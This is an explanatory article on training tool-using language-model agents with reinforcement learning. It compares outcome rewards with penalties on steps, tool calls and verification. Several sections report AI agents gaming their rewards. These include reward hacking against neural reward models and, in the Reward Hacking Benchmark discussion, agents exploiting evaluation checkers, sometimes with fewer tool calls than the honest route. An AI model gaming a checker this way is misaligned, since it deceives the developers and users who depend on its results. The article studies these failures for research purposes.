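# Rewarding language-model agents for how they work: step counts, exploration and verification as reinforcement learning signals

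## How tool-using agents are trained, and what can be rewarded

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop, using tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a command line. Developers usually teach the model basic skills by training it on text and worked examples, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training process updates the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the outcome, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

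Each attempt also leaves a log of how many searches the agent ran, how often it repeated itself, and whether it tested its code before submitting it. Researchers disagree about whether measures taken from that log belong in the reward. Some reward only the result. Others penalize every step or tool call, or reward steps that find something new or check the work. Still others measure the process but don't use the measurements in training. Part of the disagreement is about algorithms. The common training methods turn a score into an update in different ways, so the same step count can have a large effect in one method and none in another.

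### The agent loop

*ReAct* (2022) gave the loop its usual form. The model writes its reasoning, issues an action such as a search query, receives an observation (the text that the tool returns), and then reasons again with the observation in its context. The reasoning changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, so it uses tokens and time but no tool call.

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes the harness, the software around the model. When the model writes a tool call in the right format, the harness pauses generation, runs the tool and appends the result to the model's context. After each round, the harness checks whether to stop, for instance because a set of tests passes, the agent has declared itself finished, or the agent has reached a limit on rounds. The agent's state consists of the text the model can read and the condition of the outside environment, such as files or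 a database that the agent may have changed. Trainers give every attempt its own isolated copy of the environment so that one attempt's edits can't spoil another attempt.

A trajectory, or rollout, is one full attempt, from the task to the final answer. A step, or turn, is one round of acting and observing, and it can include several tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs the weather in every city of a province. If there are ten cities, the agent can send ten queries at once, which makes ten calls in one step, or send them one after another, which makes ten calls in ten steps.

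The trainer computes an outcome reward only from the final answer or product. A process metric is any measurable property of a trajectory other than its result. A process reward is a part of the training reward based on a process metric or on a judgment of single steps. For example, every trajectory has a step count, but only some training runs use it as a process reward. A process reward model is a model that scores each step of a trajectory.

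### From score to update

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$: the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the token $a_t$ when the state so far is $s_t$. Policy gradient methods estimate the direction in which to change the weights as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

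Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over sampled tokens, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make the token more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update. The reward affects the model only through the advantage. Trainers apply the update only to tokens that the agent wrote and mask the tools' output, as Wolfe explains, so that the model does not learn to predict search results.

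Repeating this update several times on the same batch of trajectories can change the policy so much that performance falls apart. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which limits the size of each change by maximising

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

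The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the batch, $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the clipped ratio can move from 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage has already become 1.3 times as likely, the clipped term is the smaller one. That term no longer changes with $\theta$, so the token adds nothing to the gradient. If the same token has a negative advantage, the unclipped term is smaller, and the update still lowers the token's probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty.

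PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, a second network $V(s_t)$ that predicts the reward still to come. The trainer then computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received at time $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight later terms carry. This is generalised advantage estimation. For an agent it has a useful property. If the value model puts the chance of success at 0.3 before a search and at 0.8 after it, then (with $\gamma = 1$ and no reward for the search itself) $\delta_t$ is +0.5. The search earns credit although the only reward in the system is for the final answer. This is one way of doing credit assignment, working out which steps caused the success or failure. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026)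 applies it at the level of whole actions, so that all tokens of one action share that step's advantage.

All of this depends on the value model being accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that a reward which arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a value model that is right at every earlier one. The paper's alternative, GRPO, drops the value model. For each task $q$ the trainer samples a group of $G$ trajectories $o_1, \dots, o_G$, scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and compares them with one another:

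$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of trajectory $i$ then gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The objective is otherwise close to PPO's:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{C_{i,t} - \beta K_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right].$$

In this formula, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in trajectory $i$. $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term (the minimum inside $L^{\text{CLIP}}$) for token $t$ of that trajectory, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage. The term $K_{i,t}$, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; it estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two at that token. Since the baseline comes entirely from the group, the group has to be fairly large. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 outputs per question, and the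 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards. A process reward model scores each step, the trainer normalises those scores over all steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If every step has a normalised score of +0.5, the first token gets an advantage of +5 in a ten-step trajectory but only +1 in a two-step one. The scheme can therefore reward taking more steps as well as taking better ones.

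*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, but some developers of coding agents have gone back to PPO. When a long session outgrows the model's context, the harness can summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. This splits one trajectory into several training samples with different beginnings, so it is no longer obvious which samples GRPO should compare. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing PPO, along with being able to give the value model information that the agent never sees, such as test results. Wolfe reports that the training of the GLM-5.2 model also went back to PPO, for much the same reason.

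### Training on preferences

PPO and GRPO need a steady supply of fresh trajectories from the current policy. Preference methods can learn from a fixed collection, a distinction that *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) uses to divide the field. The best-known of them is DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a familiar objective: maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ for output $y$ on prompt $x$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy $\pi_r$ that solves this problem satisfies

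$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ therefore cancels, and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains is a loss on pairs, each with a preferred output $y_w$ and a dispreferred output $y_l$:

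$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\right)\right], \qquad h(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $h(y)$ is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply for an output, without the $Z(x)$ term, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an agent, $x$ is the task and the two outputs are a better and a worse trajectory. Minimising the loss makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss uses only the order of the pair, not how much better one trajectory was or which of its steps made the difference. It also provides no signal about behaviour missing from the data, which is why *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025)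 ties DPO's performance to the quality and coverage of a static dataset.

KTO does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single outputs, each with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". With $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\left(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

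The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (with $\lambda_y$ standing for whichever applies) compensate for an imbalance between the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The reference point $z_0$ is the overall KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. A desirable output lowers the loss only to the extent that its log-likelihood has risen by more than $z_0$. Computing $z_0$ exactly would need fresh samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match prompts with outputs that belong to other prompts in the same small batch, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. For feedback in the form of scores, the simplest conversion they suggest is to label outputs above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. In one of their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better than its DPO counterpart after they discarded 90% of the desirable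 examples. Both papers trained on ordinary text responses, such as dialogue, and neither tested trajectories with tool calls.

### What there is to measure

Yang and colleagues approximate what an agent costs as

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{agent}} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{tool}}\text{Cost}_{\text{tool}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{mem}}\text{Cost}_{\text{mem}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{retry}}\text{Cost}_{\text{retry}},$$

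where $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens generated, $\alpha$ is the price of one token in time or money, and each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent used tools, memory or retries and 0 if it did not. The formula covers only expense. The process metrics in use cover more than that, and some are far easier to compute than others.

- Steps: the harness counts rounds of acting and observing. One benchmark in Yang and colleagues' survey, Evo-Memory, reports how many steps an agent needs to reach its goal.
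- Tool calls: a program counts them in the log, in total or per tool, and can compare the count with a reference solution. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget from the number of calls in the known solution and then adds some slack, because a budget with no slack punished legitimate exploration on complex tasks.
- Tokens: the count can include only what the model writes, or also what it reads. The choice matters, because each step's text becomes part of the next step's input. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history each time, an agent rereads 1,000 tokens of its own history over two steps and 28,000 over eight.
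- Elapsed time: a clock runs from the task to the answer. The result depends on hardware, on server load and on how many calls run in parallel. Definitions also vary, and Yang and colleagues found that several memory systems report the time for searching and reasoning but leave out the time for building the memory.
- Invalid actions: the harness counts calls that fail to parse, name a tool that does not exist or return an error.
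- Repeated actions: the simplest test is whether the tool and its arguments match an earlier call exactly. That test wrongly flags an agent that runs the same test suite again after changing the code, and it misses a reworded version of an old query. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) uses a judge model, which marks a call as redundant when it goes after evidence that the agent already has.
- New information: this needs something to measure the information against. *IG-Search* (2026) computes how likely the model finds the correct answer with the retrieved documents in its context, and compares that with an average over randomly chosen documents. The unit is the log-probability per token of the answer. *StepSearch* (2025) works from the documents that a solution requires. For each of them it keeps a record of the closest match so far, credits a new search with the average improvement on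 those records, and subtracts a penalty for redundancy.
- Checks: a program can look for recognisable events, such as a test run after the last edit, or a judge model can read the log. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, describe two kinds of behaviour that would count. In Chain-of-Verification the model writes questions about its own claims and then revises its answer; in CRITIC it tests its output with a search engine or another tool. Counting checks is easy compared with telling whether a given check could have exposed a mistake.

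The first five metrics need only the log and a clock, so a developer can compute them on any task, including tasks with no known answer. The information metrics need a correct answer or a set of correct documents, so they are mostly limited to training and benchmarks. A judge model can work without either, but then its errors affect the metric. None of these metrics is very informative alone. Yang and colleagues argue that a method that uses few resources but fails at the task is not usefully efficient, and they recommend comparing resource use only between agents with similar success rates.

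### Where a metric can enter training

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one research question. The first is correct with 2 searches, the second correct with 6, the third wrong with 1 and the fourth wrong with 8. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to both correct attempts and −1 to both wrong ones, regardless of how many searches each used. (This uses the population standard deviation, as Wolfe's example code does; the sample standard deviation would give ±0.87.) If three of the searches in the second attempt repeated an earlier query, the update makes those repeated searches more likely as well.

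The simplest way to use the search count is to include it in the total reward. An additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount per search from every attempt, successful or not. At 0.05 per search, the four rewards become 0.9, 0.7, −0.05 and −0.4. The shorter success now has a larger advantage than the longer one, but the shorter failure also has a larger advantage than the longer failure. A gated reward applies the penalty only to correct attempts, so the two successes get different rewards and the two failures get the same reward.

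| Attempt | Outcome only | 0.05 charged per search | Same charge, correct attempts only | Separate advantage for few searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 searches | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.23 | +1.79 |
| Correct, 6 searches | +1.00 | +0.78 | +0.74 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, 1 search | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.98 | +0.14 |
| Wrong, 8 searches | −1.00 | −1.29 | −0.98 | −2.31 |

If the additive penalty is above about 0.15 per search, the quick wrong answer has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Above 0.2, the quick wrong answer also outranks the correct answer that took six searches. Published designs often tie the metric to correctness. *MetaForge* (2026) ranks only the correct attempts by efficiency. OTC-PO, one of the methods in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), multiplies correctness by efficiency, so a wrong answer gets no reward,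 however short it was.

Even with gating, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a small penalty on searches. If four attempts are all correct and use 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches, their outcome rewards are equal and cancel out, leaving only the difference in search penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001 per search. On tasks that the agent already solves reliably, a penalty that designers meant as a tie-breaker becomes the whole training signal.

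A metric can also be used to reward individual steps. *StepSearch* does this with PPO, scoring each search for the information it gains. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes penalties for erroneous tool calls and for patches that make the code worse, applied to the turn where the error occurs so that the rest of the trajectory is not penalized. Placement matters less when every step has the same penalty. A penalty of 0.05 at each of six steps adds up to the same total as a penalty of 0.3 at the end. In PPO without discounting, the two also give the same advantages if the value model is exact, because it can account for the number of steps already taken. Step rewards add information when their values differ between steps, as they do when a search repeats an earlier query or finds the missing document.

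A third option is to give the metric its own advantage. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales them across the batch, to keep distinctions that GRPO loses when it normalises a sum. Suppose there are two attempts and two rewards worth 1 point each. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives −1 and +1 whether the other earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second. The last column of the table applies this method to the four attempts, before the rescaling, with equal weight on correctness and on few searches. The wrong answer after one search gets a positive advantage, and keeps one until the weight on few searches drops below about 0.88. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) avoids this by applying a process score only to failed trajectories, which are ranked against one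 another by how much of the task they completed. Under that rule, the failure with eight searches could well rank above the failure with one, whereas a penalty per search would rank it below.

Preference training has no reward to add a term to, so the metric has to be applied when the training data is paired or labeled. If only correctness counts, the two correct and two wrong attempts yield four DPO pairs, each success against each failure. A rule that prefers fewer searches among correct attempts adds a fifth pair, 2 searches over 6. The loss doesn't depend on the size of that gap, so a pair of 5 searches over 6 would count the same. KTO needs each attempt labeled desirable or undesirable, and the labeling rule can change what the model learns about correct attempts. If "desirable" means correct within four searches, the 6-search success gets the same label as the two wrong answers, and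 training then makes all three less likely.

Metrics can also be used to select data for online training. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that use tools to examine images. It selects training examples by measuring whether a tool's output changes the result of a task, then rewards only the correct answer.

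## The case for rewarding only the final outcome

Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants working code and seldom cares how many steps the fix took, as long as the bill is reasonable. Process metrics are proxies for that result or its cost, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding behavior that improves a proxy without improving what it is meant to measure. A large enough process penalty added to the reward can also make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, which never happens when only the outcome is rewarded.

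Programs that check final outcomes can also be harder to fool than judges of individual steps. A program that compares an answer with a reference, or runs code against tests, applies the same rule every time. A judge of steps is usually another language model that estimates whether each step helped. A forty-step trajectory gives the judge forty chances to be wrong, and any error the judge makes regularly will probably show up in a training run that samples hundreds of thousands of trajectories.

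According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning models, DeepSeek used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps. It had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, meaning that the model being trained earned high reward in a way that did not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the pipeline. The reward for the first model, R1-Zero, gave equal weight to a correct answer, checked by rule, and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

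The developers had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists their reasons for abandoning them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that judges steps is prone to reward hacking and needs its own retraining pipeline. Steps are easier to define for agents that use tools, since the harness already divides the trajectory into steps. Judging those steps is at least as hard, because the value of a seventh search, unlike the correctness of a line of algebra, may depend on what the agent would have done without it.

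The last argument is that rewarding only the outcome leaves a model free to find its own way of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any worked examples because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns limit what a model explores. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it received no separate reward for doing either. A per-token penalty would have discouraged longer responses from the start of training.

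R1-Zero used no tools, so this is evidence about reasoning and only indirectly about tool calls. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek made an exception for the later R1 model and added a process reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This reward made performance slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. The case for rewarding only the outcome is therefore weaker when people have to read the reasoning.

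### The standard recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to an agent with a search engine, and its method became the standard outcome-only recipe for search agents. The prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, search as many times as it chooses, and then answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The method uses no reward model and gives no reward for correct formatting. Jin and colleagues trained mainly with PPO, allowed at most four actions per question, and did not discount later rewards, so extra searches within that limit carried no penalty.

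They trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on seven. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average. Models from the same family scored 30.4% with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages once before answering, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, reaching 32.5% compared with 27.0% for retrieval-augmented generation.

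The choice of algorithm also mattered. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after enough training. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, GRPO scored 35.0% and PPO scored 43.1%. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of that model, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO.

The recipe also works with a different tool. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, gave a model a calculator for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They first taught it to use the calculator from worked examples, then trained it with rewards based on the final answer. The share of puzzles it solved at the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 66.0%. Their best method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed. In their run, it discarded 60.7% of the groups.

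### Long tasks

PPO's value model can spread credit for a final answer over earlier steps, and there is a proof that GRPO contains an implicit process reward. But the main difficulty with outcome rewards on long tasks is that GRPO learns nothing when every attempt at a task gets the same score, and on a hard task every attempt may well fail. Many researchers have concluded that small open models soon reach a ceiling under outcome-only training, and have added step rewards, worked examples or libraries of skills.

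Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the ceiling comes from how people train. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, the chance that a group is informative is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with thirty-two. When only one attempt succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and gives each failure $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so a single trajectory, possibly a lucky one, dominates the update. Such lone successes make up a larger share of the informative groups when groups are small. At a 5% success rate, if attempts are independent, they account for about 83% of the informative groups of eight but only about 40% of those of thirty-two. Pu and colleagues think this is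 why earlier studies found that the hardest tasks harmed training and removed those tasks.

CANOPY samples more attempts at each task and keeps the hardest tasks in the training set. It also tries to stop the policy from narrowing as it meets the same few tasks repeatedly, by making only one update per batch of trajectories and using a light KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model.

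CANOPY also changes how the loss is averaged. GRPO's usual objective divides each trajectory's contribution by its length, so tokens in long successful trajectories get less weight than tokens in short ones. This introduces a length bias even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Pu and colleagues argue that this bias undervalues trajectories in which an agent makes mistakes and recovers from them, so they weight all the agent's tokens equally.

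The method was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in nine simulated applications. The agent repeatedly writes Python code, runs it and reads the result. Hidden tests then check the final state, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on just 90 tasks, with 32 attempts at each task in each of 90 rounds, for a total of 259,200 trajectories and about 2,690 GPU-hours.

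Training raised the model's completion rate from 32.4% to 83.2% on the standard test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. The trained model's scores are averages over four runs. A single run submitted to the public leaderboard in February 2026 scored 86.9% and 67.6% and ranked first at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward there included a 0.2 penalty for producing no testable patch, so it was not strictly binary.

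Some of the AppWorld result came from letting the agent work for longer. Pu and colleagues trained the agent with a limit of 50 turns, then tested it with a limit of 100, more context and different sampling settings. These changes raised the score on the harder set from 54.6% to 66.1%. An agent that had never been penalised for taking steps evidently made good use of extra ones, and an agent trained to economise might not have done the same.

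To find out which ingredients mattered, they retrained the model with one setting changed at a time.

| Training setup | Standard test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each trajectory first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |
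| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

The row on partial credit is the most relevant to the dispute over process rewards, but it is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The share of tests passed is still an outcome reward, because it is computed from the final state. None of these runs penalized steps or rewarded new information or checks, so they show what outcome rewards can achieve but not whether a process reward would have added something. Pu and colleagues also acknowledge that the 1.8-point difference is close to the noise, since they trained each variant only once.

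The largest drops are also hard to interpret. The version with eight attempts per task was trained on a quarter as many trajectories, so its drop could come from less training data as well as smaller groups. A developer who can't run thirty-two attempts at every task may still find a denser reward worthwhile.

The method also needs a reliable outcome signal. If a server crashes, a binary reward counts the crash as the agent's failure. Similar runs stalled at around 47% before the team stabilised its servers, and comparable ones reached 73% to 74% afterwards. Both benchmarks involve running code that a program can check, and Pu and colleagues make no claim for open-ended research or other work without an automatic checker.

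### When calls fall without a charge

Agents sometimes learn to make fewer tool calls without being penalized for them, which weakens the objection that outcome rewards lead to waste. In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, using tools that read text, zoom in or draw reference lines. After training it on worked examples, they used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average number of tool calls fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 by steps 250 to 300. The model's written output grew from about 66 tokens to about 85.

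An outcome reward can have this effect if the calls lead to wrong answers. A badly aimed zoom or a misread label lowers the chance of a correct answer, so training makes such calls less likely. Su and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to call tools only where they help. Test accuracy supports this conclusion, as it rose from 45.7% before reinforcement learning to 59.4% after it, while similar training without the tools' visual output reached only 51.6%. But an average of 0.12 calls means that at least 88% of samples involved no call. The average could be about the same if the agent had stopped using tools for most questions, including some where they would have helped.

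Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, compared two ways agents use tools such as a code interpreter. Most of the test problems were mathematical. Agents in what they call the deliberative mode thought for longer before each tool call and made fewer calls than agents in the reactive mode. The strongest agents were consistently deliberative, and more than 70% of their tool calls succeeded, a substantially higher rate than that of the reactive agents.

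These agents were rewarded for more than the final outcome, though. The reward added 0.1 for each tool call, up to a limit, and some training recipes also penalized overlong output. The deliberative agents made fewer calls even though calls earned a bonus, which makes the pattern more striking. It doesn't prove that deliberation caused the better results, because the agents also differed in their underlying models and training recipes. A stronger model may need fewer calls.

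Yu and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. It rarely called tools at first, and during training it stopped altogether. This failure is called call-count collapse. The bonus did not prevent it, probably because GRPO can only reinforce differences among sampled attempts, and if none of them includes a tool call, none earns the bonus. When the model was given worked examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, it kept calling tools.

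In Xu and Wang's calculator experiment, reward and tool use both collapsed after about 30 training steps under plain GRPO, while the other three algorithms ran for at least 100 steps without collapsing on the same kind of reward. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to noisy updates, which GRPO produces when it divides by the very small standard deviation of a group whose rewards are nearly identical. A falling call count can therefore mean that the agent is becoming more skilled or that training is failing, and anyone training on outcomes alone has to check more than the count to tell which.

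### Free calls and fallible checkers

An outcome reward does not, however, discourage calls that are useless but harmless. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the number of searches per question rose during training. Much of that increase was surely useful, since many of the questions need more than one fact. But in one of their examples, the agent makes an unnecessary search. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. The agent's first search identifies Britney Spears, and its second finds that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It already has the answer at that point, but it searches for the location of McComb, Mississippi, before responding.

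Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification, but the agent's reasoning just before it, that it still needs to find out which city and state McComb is in, reads more like confusion. Either way, an outcome reward reinforces the search if the final answer is correct. Researchers can measure the share of calls that an agent could drop without changing its answer, but an outcome reward discourages those calls only when they start to cause wrong answers, for instance by using up the turn limit. A limit of four actions keeps spending down, but it applies equally to a question that needs one search and a question that needs five.

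The more serious weakness in the argument for outcome rewards is that it depends on a good checker, and agents can exploit ordinary ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models multi-step jobs such as processing data, analysing logs and speeding up code. Each job could be solved honestly and had an evaluation set-up modelled on common practice. A program outside the agent's reach checked the results, while a separate set of rules searched the agent's log for attempts to exploit the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

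DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using rule-checked rewards. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining, but its later training relied mainly on worked examples. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.6%; the interval for R1-Zero was 10.0% to 18.5%. The gap appeared in all four families of task. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not in a single ingredient. R1-Zero also lacked the helpfulness and harmlessness training that DeepSeek later gave to R1, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is discouraging for outcome-only training, since R1-Zero is its purest example.

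Exploitation also became more common as honest solutions became longer. On harder versions of the tasks, where the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, the exploitation rate rose for every model, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Penalising steps would not obviously help. In one of Thaman's logged runs, the exploit took two tool calls, while the honest route takes about eight, so the penalty would have favoured the exploit.

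A supporter of outcome rewards would fix the checker, and good evidence supports this. When Thaman tightened the evaluation set-up, for example by restricting which files the agent could reach, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But those figures come from finished models. A model in training gets many thousands of attempts at the same checker, and each successful exploit makes the next one more likely.

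## The case for charging for steps and tool calls

The agent that looked up the location of McComb, Mississippi, after it had found its answer lost no reward for the extra search. But whoever runs such an agent still pays the search provider for the query, and users wait while tools run. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each call also adds computation to every later turn, because the model rereads the result each time.

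The argument for charging is that when several trajectories reach the same correct answer, the user gains nothing from the longer ones, so training should favour the shortest. This assumes that a correct answer is worth the same however the agent reached it, which isn't always true. An agent that guesses a date correctly earns the same outcome reward as one that looks it up, but the guesser will be wrong more often on later questions. Supporters can reply that training samples many attempts, so a habit of guessing loses more reward through wrong answers than it saves on calls, but this holds only if the charge is small enough.

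### How much agents waste

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions that a model can answer without tools but calls a tool for anyway. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tested two GPT-based agent systems on 50 problems that needed no tools, and instructed them to use tools only when necessary. The agents still called tools and took about ten times as long as a GPT model working alone.

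Training on outcomes can make this worse. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model an optional translation tool for tasks in 22 languages, with no charge for using it. Early in training, tool use rose first for the languages that the model understood least. Later the model called the tool twice on nearly every input, including mathematics problems in widely used languages, where translation brought no gain. (Simple charges cured this, but they also suppressed calls for the languages that needed them.)

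Ye and colleagues looked for wasted tool calls in 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with varied tools, by models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In 82.8% of the attempts, they found at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with its neighbour without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Such calls made up 68% of all calls. The proportion of affected attempts was similar for both models, so a larger model may not solve the problem. However, these calls were judged in hindsight. An agent can't always know beforehand which of three searches will find the document, so some of the 68% were probably reasonable to make.

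### Teaching restraint by example

*SMART* tried to reduce overuse of tools with supervised training, before anyone had penalized tool calls in a reinforcement learning reward. Qian and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 questions covering mathematics, facts that change over time, and vague requests that require asking the user for details. Each question has some parts that need a tool and others that don't. GPT-4o split the questions into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and wrote a short justification. The researchers then trained five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on these examples.

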